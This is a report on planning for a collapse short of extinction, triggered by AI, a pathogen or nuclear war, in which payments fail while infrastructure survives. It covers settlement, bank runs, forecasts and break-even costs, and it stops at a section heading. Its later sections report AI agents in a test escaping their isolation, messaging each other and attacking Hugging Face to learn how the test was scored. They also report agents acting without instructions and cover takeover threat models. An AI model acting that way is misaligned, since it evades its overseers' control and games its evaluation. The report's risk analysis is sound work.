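# Planning for a collapse short of extinction in which finance fails and physical infrastructure survives

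## What a collapse short of extinction means, and what the financial system does

In a non-existential collapse, the systems that supply a society break down, but most people survive and recovery is possible. Such a collapse could start in finance. A misused AI system, a rogue one (acting outside its developers' or users' control), a released pathogen or a nuclear exchange could disable payments, bank records and credit while power plants, roads, farms and factories still stood. On the first morning, the lights are on and a food warehouse outside the city is fully stocked, but its staff have not been paid. The company's transfer to its haulage firm has failed, and the driver's fuel card does not work. At the supermarket the warehouse supplies, customers with money in the bank cannot pay for food. This is the planning case, a scenario detailed enough to prepare for and test against, whether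 or not it is the most likely one.

A very mild version of this happened on 16 November 2026, when a software bug hit JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) reported that thousands of customers at several major banks had trouble reaching their accounts. *Banking outage leaves local business owner unable to pay employees* (WSB-TV, 2026) describes a Chase customer in Buford, Georgia, whose staff were not paid that day. The bank's systems were recovering within hours, according to *JPMorgan Chase systems recovering following hourslong nationwide technical outage* (Mack, Casiano and Curto, 2026), whereas in the planning case they stay down.

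### Where the case falls among catastrophes

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, notes that the term includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers, even if people survive it. The United States Code uses a narrower definition, limiting "existential risk" to outcomes that would result in human extinction. It puts events that would significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide under "global catastrophic risk". Planners who use both academic and official documents have to check which definition applies.

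There is no agreed threshold for a global catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists two. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed ten million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and the Global Challenges Foundation uses the death of a tenth of the world's population. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) require the loss of a quarter of the population together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, and call the loss of a tenth "global decimation". They describe the figures as partly arbitrary, though a loss of a tenth has historical precedent, unlike a loss of a quarter. In a population of about eight billion, those shares are about 800 million and two billion deaths. By comparison, the 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population.

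Whether the planning case counts as a global catastrophe depends on the threshold. Ten trillion dollars is roughly one month of the world's output, so a worldwide payments failure lasting about three months could qualify on damage alone, with comparatively few deaths. It would fall far short of the standard used by Kemp and colleagues, but death tolls are a poor measure of a disaster that begins in the financial system.

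Collapse is better gauged by what a society can still do. The article *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* defines societal collapse as a steep decline in the material and organizational capacities that provide food, housing and security. This definition needs a quantity that falls and a threshold below which basic functions fail. In the planning case, organizational capacity falls first while material capacity holds, at least for a while. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the general point that a society may keep its equipment, expertise and knowledge but lose the ability to mobilize them where people need them. The planning case depends heavily on how long physical infrastructure can keep running without the financial system, which is an open question.

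Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish a collapse's duration from its recoverability. A collapse can last for generations and still be recoverable, and failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. They point out that a financial collapse does not by itself imply human extinction, since people live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees. They also warn that a society can recover from a collapse and still have permanently lost control over its own future. If a rogue AI set off the crisis, people might rebuild every bank and still be unable to control the AI. Such an outcome is existential and lies outside the planning case, even if payments work again.

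### One purchase, from card to settlement

When a shopper pays $60 for groceries by card, the money comes out of a deposit. A deposit is a claim on a bank, meaning that the bank owes the shopper money and has promised to pay it on demand. Against its deposits the bank holds mostly loans and bonds, plus a smaller amount of cash and central bank reserves, which are the balances that banks keep in accounts at the central bank.

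When the card touches the terminal, a message travels to the shop's bank and then through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the shopper's bank. That bank's computers look up the balance, check for fraud, set $60 aside and return an approval, usually within a couple of seconds. The shopper leaves with the food, but the shop has only a promise of the money, because a payment is an instruction to move money. Settlement, the final transfer between banks that completes the payment, commonly comes a day or more later for cards. The network adds up what each bank's customers have spent and received to get one net sum per bank. In the simplest arrangement, the central bank then lowers the reserve balance of the shopper's bank and raises that of the shop's bank, which credits the shop with $60 less fees.

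The shop probably bought the groceries from the wholesaler on trade credit, which means the goods are delivered now and paid for later. In foreign trade, the term also covers the bank guarantees that make a distant seller willing to ship. The shop needs the shopper's $60, and many other customers' payments, to pay the wholesaler and its own staff at the end of the month.

The purchase can fail if the message doesn't get through, the record of the balance is wrong, a bank lacks the reserves to settle, or the shop stops believing that settlement will come. The Chase outage was a failure of access. Nothing in the coverage suggests that anyone's balance was wrong, and a Chase spokesman told Bussewitz and Sweet that other banks saw delays only in transactions with Chase. The operator of Zelle, a service for sending money between people's bank accounts, reported that its network was fully operational,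 but customers still had trouble with it because a payment needs a working bank at both ends.

Data integrity means that account records are correct and trusted. Losing it is worse than losing access to the records. A bank without access can close until it regains it, but a bank that cannot trust its records does not know whom it owes, and each payment it makes on a false balance adds an error that somebody will have to find later.

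A bank can also fail even if all its computers work, because it can be solvent without being liquid. A bank is solvent if it owns more than it owes, and liquid if it has the money to pay what is due today. A bank with $95 million in loans, $10 million in cash and reserves and $95 million in deposits is solvent by $10 million. If its depositors ask for $15 million today, it cannot pay them in full, because it has only $10 million available and its borrowers will repay their loans over years.

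That gap makes a bank run rational. A run is a mass withdrawal by depositors who fear that others will withdraw first. The bank pays in order of arrival, so those at the front of the queue get everything and those at the back may have to wait, or lose part of their money if the bank has had to sell its loans cheaply to raise cash. A depositor who thinks the bank is sound but expects others to withdraw does better to withdraw too. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a sociological critique of AI risk scenarios, uses the run as an example of a self-fulfilling belief, because panic ruins the bank whether or not its finances justified the panic.

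Most rich countries discourage bank runs with deposit insurance, which repays customers of a failed bank up to a limit, and with central bank loans to solvent banks that are short of cash. Both require accurate records. An insurer has to know how much each customer held before it can repay them, and a central bank cannot judge whether a bank is solvent from corrupted books.

### Outage, closure and collapse

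*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), on preparing for AI systems that escape human control, rates outcomes by severity and persistence. Its lower marker is $1.4 billion of damage, the highest economic threshold that US officials used in a national risk assessment to identify an event of national importance. Its upper marker is illustrative, because a search of the literature found no numerical definition of existential catastrophe. In a financial failure, most of the harm comes from persistence. Households and firms can get through the first days on reserves such as cash, stored food and suppliers' willingness to wait for payment, but these run down. The scale below is therefore based on duration and the condition of the records.

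| Step | Duration | Records and trust | What people face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Days at most | Records are correct, and people expect service to return | Late wages, failed card payments |
| Closure | Weeks | Records survive, though banks may need time to check or rebuild them | Missed payrolls, unpaid suppliers, dwindling cash |
| Collapse | Months or more | Records are gone or in dispute, or people no longer accept the banks' promises | No agreed account of who owns and owes what |

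A bank that loses its ledger and restores it from a good copy in ten days has gone through a closure. An outage that stops payments for months but leaves every record intact is also a closure, but it becomes a collapse when people stop believing that their deposits will ever buy anything.

The steps are much easier to tell apart afterwards than at the time. Chase announced that customers still had access to their accounts and funds, but the business owner in Buford told WSB-TV that she could not get into hers and that the bank could not say when she would. Three hours into a failure, someone who has to make payroll cannot tell an outage from a closure, so a plan for the longer cases has to start working before anyone knows which case it is.

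### Sudden blows and accumulated damage

A small shock to a weak system can cause the same collapse as a large shock to a sound one. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) bases a theory of AI catastrophe on this difference. Under its decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system (one more capable than any human) causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The damage comes from a single source, reaches almost every system at once and accelerates in one direction. Under its accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions from many AI systems wear down economic, political and social institutions until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. This damage spreads through particular clusters of institutions and grows as separate harms interact.

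Her example of accumulation is set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, job losses and unstable markets have already weakened society when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets collapse, riots follow, long-standing distrust hinders repairs, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Electricity fails before finance in this scenario, whereas in the planning case finance fails and physical infrastructure survives. That is the main reason for hope in the planning case, because a country with power and working roads has far more to rebuild with.

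*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "decisive" differently, to describe a rapid collapse that begins when several AI systems interact and push infrastructure or financial markets past a threshold. No single system has to pursue a harmful goal. The trigger is easy to identify, but the vulnerability has built up beforehand. This account fits the planning case better than either of Kasirzadeh's pure types because the trigger is sudden and the extent of the damage depends on years of earlier decisions about backups, cash and shared suppliers.

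Three legal scholars put those earlier decisions at the centre. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that research on extreme risk pays too much attention to spectacular causes, when civilizations have mostly declined slowly, through tangled and undramatic processes. They write risk as a product:

Risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside source of harm, vulnerability is a weakness in the system it strikes, and exposure is the contact between the two. An earthquake endangers a city only if the buildings can fall and the city stands in an earthquake zone. For a payment failure, the hazard is whatever stops the banks' computers. A shop that can sell only by card is vulnerable, and exposure grows with the number of shops and banks that rely on the system that stopped. Multiplying the three is more a way of thinking than a measurement,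 and Liu and colleagues concede that some hazards are so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter. The multiplication is useful for deciding where to work, because a grocer or a town council cannot change the hazard but can do a good deal to reduce vulnerability and exposure.

Kasirzadeh and Jedlička disagree about how much weight accumulated damage should carry. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity or its chance of recovery. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now travel fast and far, but weak evidence that they do permanent damage, because economies recovered. Jedlička objects that in gradual scenarios such as hers, every feedback makes matters worse, while real societies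 notice trouble, argue about it and change course. He is right that societies make such corrections, and a shopkeeper who lets regular customers run up a tab is a small example. But he doesn't estimate how strong these corrections are, and his own example of the bank run shows that people's reactions can also ruin a sound institution, so a plan should not rely on such corrections without testing them.

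### The four parts of a scenario

Disaster scenarios often move from a plausible beginning to an enormous end without justifying the steps between. To avoid this, Sienicki and Sienicki split any scenario into an initiating failure, its spread, the failure of a protective barrier and the loss of realistic means of recovery. Each part needs its own explanation, and evidence for one does not establish the next. For instance, proof that someone could disable a payment system does not show that the damage would reach the food supply.

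In the Chase outage, for example, the initiating failure was a software bug. It spread to people at other banks who were dealing with Chase customers, but hardly any further. The other banks and the Zelle network kept running on their own systems, so the main barrier held. The means of recovery were intact, and Chase was restoring service by the evening.

In the planning case every part has to go worse, and the planner has to specify how. For the initiating failure, that means stating what it stops and for how long. The planner then has to trace how the damage spreads from payments to wages, from wages to attendance at work, and from unpaid invoices to deliveries, and say what might stop it at each step. The barriers include backup records, emergency lending, cash and the rule books that let banks operate by hand. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that seemingly separate safeguards can fail together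 if they rely on the same communications or institutions, so their dependencies matter more than their number.

The fourth part decides whether the disaster stays short of existential, and a simple identity shows its weight. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, and let Q be the probability that humanity avoids every permanent endpoint (extinction, irreversible collapse, lasting loss of control) once C has happened. Then:

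P(C happens and ends in a permanent loss) = P(C) × (1 − Q)

With invented numbers, if C has a 1 in 100 chance and Q is 90 percent, the chance of a catastrophe without recovery is 1 in 1,000. Raising Q to 95 percent halves that chance, even though the catastrophe remains just as likely. Preparing for recovery therefore reduces existential risk even where prevention has reached its limit. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that Q can be misleading as a score. If a policy prevents the milder catastrophes, the remaining ones are harsher on average, so Q can drop even as the total risk falls.

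The planning case assumes that the power plants, roads, farms and factories needed for recovery survive, along with most of the people who run them. The planner still has to show that a usable copy of the account records survives somewhere the triggering event did not reach, and that enough people will accept it as accurate.

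## Deciding whether the case deserves a plan

A household, bank or town has to decide whether to prepare for a collapse of payments before working out how. The same money and attention could go to preparing for floods, fires and burglaries, which happen to somebody every week.

### Who plans for it, and on what grounds

In October 2026 the news site Axios ran two reports on "day after" planning, which prepares for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through such scenarios. They expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that would cut off financial services or the internet, and possibly power and water. Many leading AI researchers and executives regard a major incident as inevitable, and many industry insiders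 told Curi they expected one within six to twelve months. But an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's exercises cover a range of scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

These people know the technology, but their planning is mostly political. The companies expect a public revolt after the event, and by Curi's account they spend most of their effort educating members of Congress, hoping to shape the laws that follow. The report is therefore decent evidence that insiders take seriously an attack that stops payments, but it doesn't help estimate how long payments would stay down. The six-to-twelve-month forecast also lacks a probability and a definition of "major event", so nobody will be able to judge whether it was right.

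*Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (Mills, 2026) reports that the largest US banks have been planning how to protect accounts, reassure customers and keep operating through a large-scale attack. Several of them had helped to test Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model for hacking, and they are planning partly because such systems concern them. They are also planning because providers of critical infrastructure have to prepare for scenarios whether or not they expect them, so a bank's plan is only weak evidence that the scenario is likely. The banks told Mills they had seen no rogue agents and no hack affecting customers' money, but they had seen customers give their passwords to AI agents, some of which then appeared to act without instructions. Mills also mentions an economist's suggestion that agents could start a bank run without any attacker, by moving their users' cash to accounts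 with higher interest rates.

The wider public took up the subject in November 2026, when several large systems failed within six days. *JD Vance says Americans don't need to stock up* (John, 2026) lists them. Microsoft's email service went down on 12 November. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights across the United States for nearly five hours, after data flooded an old telecommunications network. The Chase outage came on the 16th, with trouble at Wells Fargo, Capital One and other banks. On the 17th Apple blamed a faulty update for the loss of iCloud and other services, and the National Security Agency reported a "temporary degradation" of its classified network during maintenance. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence whatsoever" of a connection. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) reports that US officials found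 no evidence of a connection and no sign of malicious action, though members of Congress from both parties asked for briefings.

If the officials are right, the outages are weak evidence about whether the case deserves a plan. They show that large systems stop fairly often, for unrelated and ordinary reasons. A chain of failures, each causing the next, or a single failure that engineers could not repair within a week would be much more worrying.

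Sales of emergency supplies reflect how worried people are, which is a poor guide to the risk. Lotz (2026), in *Doomsday prepping goes mainstream*, reported that sales at Survival Frog, a retailer of emergency food and radios, rose 450 percent between 27 October and 16 November compared with the weeks before. Most of the recent buyers were new customers, and the warehouse chain Costco reportedly saw a surge in sales of rice, canned goods and water. But Survival Frog's sales period starts more than two weeks before the first outage. Its founder attributes the increase to official advice in Britain and the European Union to keep three days of supplies, and to a Pentagon plan for military bases to operate alone for 90 days. The outages probably added to a rush that governments had already started.

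### The argument from the middle cases

The main argument for preparing doesn't depend on anyone's forecast:

1. If everyone dies, preparation was useless.
2. If nothing goes badly wrong, preparation was unnecessary.
3. Whatever value preparation has must therefore come from the cases in between, where a great deal goes wrong and most people live.

The value of preparing is the probability of a middle case multiplied by how much preparation would help in it. This argument is appealing because someone who thinks extinction quite likely and someone who thinks it absurd can both accept it and buy the same tinned food, even if they disagree about everything else.

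The claim about extinction is nearly true of tinned food, but less true of institutions. Michael Vermeer led a study at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, of whether AI could kill everyone, and he describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute this using nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. Nuclear war did not refute it, because even launching every warhead would probably leave survivors. Disease and extreme warming remained possible routes to extinction, though immensely difficult ones.

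Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that as its objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without human support. The last requirement matters for preparation because the AI would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse. Communities that could still feed and govern themselves then would be harder to wipe out, so planning for a collapse short of extinction may also slightly reduce the chance of extinction.

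The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI which had already taken control would be in no hurry and could have billions of years to carry out its plan. This is a fair criticism of RAND's optimism about extinction, but it weakens the argument for preparing less, because the planning case already excludes people who have permanently lost control to an AI, however many of them are alive. RAND's useful result for planners is that attempts at extinction can fail in many ways, and most of those failures would leave many people needing food and some means of exchange.

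Preparation also has some use if no collapse comes. Stored food gets eaten, and a shop that can sell on paper can keep selling when its card terminal breaks. But preparation can do harm if everyone does it at once. Skinner reports that the activist Laura Loomer, who alleged a foreign attack without evidence, urged Americans to keep cash on hand. If millions of households each withdrew $500 on the evening of a bank outage, they would cause a bank run. Preparation is cheap and harmless mainly when people do it early and slowly, as when a household withdraws $20 a week for six months.

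The conclusion follows, but it only identifies the cases in which preparation could be valuable. Those middle cases might be very improbable, or preparation might make no difference in them. They also range widely, from two weeks without wages to a world in which half the population is dead. A cupboard of food isn't needed for a one-day outage and won't last through a lost decade, so it is useful only in a fairly narrow range of cases, roughly the closures and the first months of a collapse. How likely those cases are is an empirical question.

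### What forecasters have said

The largest attempt to estimate the likelihood of such disasters was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Some of its 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens or existential risk generally, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They worked through four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasons in teams, and the institute offered money for accuracy and persuasiveness. Since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, it also rewarded participants for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

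In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The table gives median forecasts for 2100. Experts' forecasts for all causes together come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the rest come from a summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute. The pathogen forecasts were collected in a separate survey after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried that open discussion would spread dangerous information.

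| Cause | Who forecast | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |
| Any cause | Experts | 20% | 6% |

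Experts on biological risk were more worried than superforecasters about engineered pathogens, at 3 percent for a catastrophe, and slightly less worried about natural ones, at 0.85 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

Dividing one column by the other shows roughly how much of the danger lies short of extinction, though a ratio of two medians is a crude measure. For AI, extinction makes up about 18 percent of the superforecasters' catastrophe figure and 25 percent of the experts'. For nuclear war it is about 2 percent. By this measure, even the more pessimistic group put most of the probability on disasters that leave survivors. This supports the argument from the middle cases, at least among these two groups, who disagreed about nearly everything else.

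Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the experts and superforecasters still disagreed after four months of paid argument, which hardly changed either side's views. They suggest that participants may have been looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and they acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to predict unprecedented events. The experts were also not a neutral sample. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quotes the full report as saying that about 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement much concerned with existential risk, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. The discussion there also describes a survey in which the public gave estimates of extinction risk six orders of magnitude lower when asked for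 odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. Experts and superforecasters are probably less suggestible than the public, but nobody in the discussion could say by how much.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 short-term questions, out of 172 in total, that had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that occurred on four tests, and experts 24.6 percent. The experts' better showing is little reason to trust their figures for 2100 more, because the institute found almost no correlation, across all participants, between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The 2022 figures for AI are best read as a record of what careful people thought before they had seen what the systems could do.

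The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives more recent figures, based on answers from the institute's standing panel on AI between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It used the same threshold of a tenth of humanity, but asked for separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress. Under slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. Under rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, the figures were 1 percent and 10 percent. The panel might give higher figures now, because the survey closed before the summer, when a swarm of AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and, as Mills puts it, kicked off an industry security crisis.

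None of these figures is a forecast of the planning case. *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, expresses doubt that anything in recorded history killed a tenth of humanity within five years, and a payments failure could ruin millions of businesses while killing far fewer people than that. A catastrophe that did kill that many might also destroy power plants and roads. The probability of the planning case could therefore be well above or well below the tournament's figures.

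Few forecasts cover a collapse confined to finance, and the nearest substitutes set their thresholds too low. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. For 18 of the risks, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10 percent if organizations carried on as usual, and they placed finance among the most vulnerable sectors for most risks. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the study, also counts "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". A hundred billion dollars is about seven hours of world output. The Forecasting Research Institute cites FBI figures showing that reported cybercrime cost Americans nearly $21 billion in 2025. Five years of losses at that rate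 would exceed the $100 billion threshold even if no bank closed.

The institute's 2026 panel also considered a smaller, AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62 percent chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70 percent, while members of the public said 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance that the event, if it happens, will come by 2031 at one in four. They most often expected it to arise from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which are the kinds of causes that could also lead to the collapse considered here.

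### Objections to preparing now

Disasters that come without warning but that people can usefully prepare for may be rare. The online essay *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* recommends learning to live without supply chains or electricity, on the grounds that advanced AI is more likely to bring war, unrest and broken infrastructure than extinction. A commenter on the same page thinks AI is unlikely to cause a sudden disaster that preparation would help with. In the commenter's view, advanced AI will either turn out not to be very dangerous or kill people whatever they have stored, and if it is slow and only collapses civilization, there will be plenty of time to prepare later. The commenter keeps supplies for ordinary disasters but sees little room in those plans for an AI one.

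This is a good objection to a bunker, but a weaker one to preparing for a payments failure. The first sign of such a failure may be a declined card, when it is already too late to shop. Even with an earlier warning, not everyone could stock up, because a shop that holds a few days of stock cannot sell a month's food to the whole town in an afternoon. Some preparations also take years, and a bank that has no independent copy of its records cannot make one after losing them. The objection still partly holds for households. Most people who bought supplies in November 2026 were able to get them, and anyone who expects several such scares before a real collapse could reasonably wait for a later one, at some risk of mistaking the collapse for another scare.

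Other critics would rather spend the effort on prevention, and they are surely right about those who can prevent something. An AI company whose own system might be the trigger does more good by containing that system than by preparing for the aftermath. Most households and grocers have no such choice, since spending $50 on prevention would not measurably reduce the risk of nuclear war. Prevention is also less of a substitute for preparation than these critics assume, because it does nothing for people caught in a catastrophe that happens anyway. *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* suggests that preparing can even help prevention, by visibly showing that people who warn about AI mean what they say. It concedes that preppers have a reputation as conspiracy theorists, so preparing may instead make those people look like conspiracy theorists too.

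On the evening of the Chase outage, the Fox News host Laura Ingraham asked Vice President JD Vance whether Americans should be "prepping for something". Vance said that friends had asked about building a bunker or storing food and water, "and my answer to that is no" (Ray, 2026, *JD Vance Dismisses Fears of Impending Crisis After Tech Outages*). He said the government saw no crisis coming, but added that people have to be prepared for everything. Several allied governments give different advice. John notes that Britain and Japan ask households to hold at least three days of supplies and that Germany recommends ten. He also cites Baruch Fischhoff, who studies risk at Carnegie Mellon University and who says that Americans' trust in the federal government is far from guaranteed.

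Vance and the Germans can both be right. "No crisis is coming" is a claim about the near future, whereas a recommendation to keep food is about rare events over many years. A vice president also has good reason not to start a rush on shops and cash machines on the night of a bank outage, whatever the intelligence agencies think of the next decade. His answer is therefore some evidence against an imminent attack, but very little evidence for or against holding supplies in general.

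### The break-even probability

Suppose that a household buys $500 of supplies, which last ten years, at a cost of $50 a year. Suppose also that they would be worth $10,000 to the household if payments collapsed. The purchase breaks even when:

Annual probability of collapse = annual cost ÷ value in the event = $50 ÷ $10,000 = 0.5%

That is one year in 200, or about a 5 percent chance over the ten years. The supplies are worth buying at that probability, even though a yearly forecast of no collapse would be right 199 times in 200.

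The value of the supplies in a collapse is the harder input to defend. It depends on how much difference they would make to the household, measured in today's money, and has little to do with the price of the food. A value of $2,000 may be too high if neighbours, relief deliveries or a shopkeeper willing to give credit would feed the family within a few days anyway. For a household with a baby on formula, even $50,000 may be too low. The cost also varies, because some supplies last twenty years and others spoil in five.

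| Annual cost | Worth $2,000 in the event | Worth $10,000 | Worth $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 ($500 over 20 years) | 1.25% | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| $50 ($500 over 10 years) | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| $100 ($500 over 5 years) | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |

The break-even probability varies by a factor of 100 across inputs that a sensible person might choose. At 4 percent interest, tying up $500 for ten years raises the annual cost to about $62 and the break-even probability to 0.6 percent. If half of all collapses gave enough warning to buy the same supplies at the last moment, buying early would help only in the other half, and the break-even probability would double. Ordinary use lowers it. If the supplies save the household $100 once every five years, in a storm or after a lost paycheck, they return $20 a year, which cuts the annual cost to $30 and the break-even probability to 0.3 percent.

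Forecasts give a rough idea of the probability. The institute's 2026 panel implies a chance of about 15 percent by 2031 (62 percent multiplied by one quarter), or roughly 3 percent a year, of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. A months-long payments collapse in a large economy would easily do that much damage, so AI-triggered collapses are a subset of these events. For the probability to reach 0.5 percent a year, about one event in six would have to be a collapse that reached this particular household. That share seems too high, because a single accident that killed 50 people would also count as an event. If the share is one in thirty, the probability is about 0.1 percent a year, and the supplies are worth buying only for someone who values them at $50,000.

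Other triggers add to the risk, though perhaps not by much. The experts' 20 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is about 0.3 percent a year, and the superforecasters' 9 percent is about 0.1 percent a year. For smaller epidemics, the median expert in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI reached certain levels of skill in biology. But card payments kept working while COVID-19 killed millions of people, so probably only a small share of such epidemics would stop card payments.

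On these figures, the risk of a financial collapse alone doesn't clearly justify spending $500 on supplies. The spending becomes reasonable if the supplies also help with storms, job losses and short outages, so it makes sense to buy ordinary things that a family would use anyway.

Written plans pass the test more easily because they cost little. If a grocer spends $1,000 of staff time every five years on a procedure for selling without cards, and the procedure would save $100,000 of spoiled food and lost sales in a long closure, it breaks even if the chance of such a closure is 0.2 percent a year. That doesn't count the procedure's value during brief card outages. A large bank has to write plans anyway, so the relevant cost is that of extending an existing plan from days to months and keeping a copy of its records that the same event could not destroy.

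## Specifying an AI trigger: rogue systems and misuse

A bank that extends its plan from days to months has to say what it is planning for. "An AI disaster" is too vague, because it could mean a criminal who uses a model to lock one bank out of its computers or a system that spreads through data centres on several continents. A usable trigger describes the event's effects precisely enough that two readers would prepare for the same thing. The planner has to specify who acts, what people lose, how many institutions the event hits at once, and how long containment takes.

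### Four questions

The actor is either a person using a model or a system acting on its own. The difference matters mainly to the people trying to end the event. A criminal usually wants money and may restore service in exchange for it, and the police may catch him. With a rogue system, there may be nobody to arrest or bargain with, and its goal may have nothing to do with banks.

The July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face shows how odd that purpose can be. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, seemingly mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. Hugging Face could not have ended the attack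 by paying a ransom, because the agents had no use for one.

The attacker may not be identified until long after shops have run short of cash. After hackers broke into South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, the country's president said there were signs of AI agents in at least some of the attacks (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). Lee (2026), in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, reported that investigators had found traces of an AI-powered hacking tool but had not identified the attacker. The traces suggest that a person was running the tool, but they don't prove it. The first week of a plan should therefore work the same way whether a person or a rogue system is responsible.

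People can lose access to their accounts, the correct records of what is in them, or their trust in the banking system. Engineers can restore access by repairing or replacing machines, but that doesn't correct a wrong record. If customers lose trust while the machines and records are fine, the bank has to offer evidence they can check or a guarantee from somebody they still believe.

One loss can lead to another. A bank that doubts its records will probably close, which cuts off access, and a bank that stays closed for a month will lose its customers' trust even if every balance is correct. The description of a trigger should therefore state which loss comes first and which one keeps payments down the longest.

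For the number of institutions, a count of banks understates the effect, because a payment needs a working bank at both ends. Suppose that banks holding a share *s* of all accounts are offline, and that people pay one another without regard to where they bank. Then:

Share of payments that fail = 1 − (1 − *s*)²

A payment fails if either the payer's or the recipient's bank is offline. If payments are spread evenly across accounts, 19 percent fail when banks holding 10 percent of accounts are offline, 51 percent fail at 30 percent of accounts, and 75 percent fail at 50 percent. Real payments are less evenly spread, since one employer's bank may handle the wages of half a town, but this formula is a better starting point than the number of banks offline.

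Containment, when the intruder can do no more harm, comes well before payments resume. The bank still has to check its systems and then restore them, so a planner needs a time estimate for each stage. The agents' attack at Hugging Face began on 11 July and wound down on the 12th as many of their runs ended. METR could not explain why so many ended then, so the attack's short duration is poor evidence that defenders can stop a similar one in two days. OpenAI later said that it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Working out what had happened took far longer than the attack itself. METR published its findings on 26 August, more than six weeks later, and OpenAI was still investigating while METR did its work.

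Different answers to the four questions produce three variants worth planning for. The figures in the table are assumptions, chosen to make each variant severe but survivable.

| | Supplier failure | Altered records | Disconnection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A criminal group using a model | Unknown for weeks | A rogue system, then the authorities |
| What people lose | Access | Correct records, then trust | Access |
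| Institutions hit | Banks with 30% of accounts | One large bank for certain, others under suspicion | Most banks in one country |
| Time to contain | 4 days | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Time until payments are normal | 5 weeks | 4 months | 6 weeks |

None of the best-documented AI incidents and tests of 2026 involved a prolonged outage of a national payment system. They help in judging whether someone could start each variant, but are much less useful for estimating how long it would last.

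### A shared supplier fails

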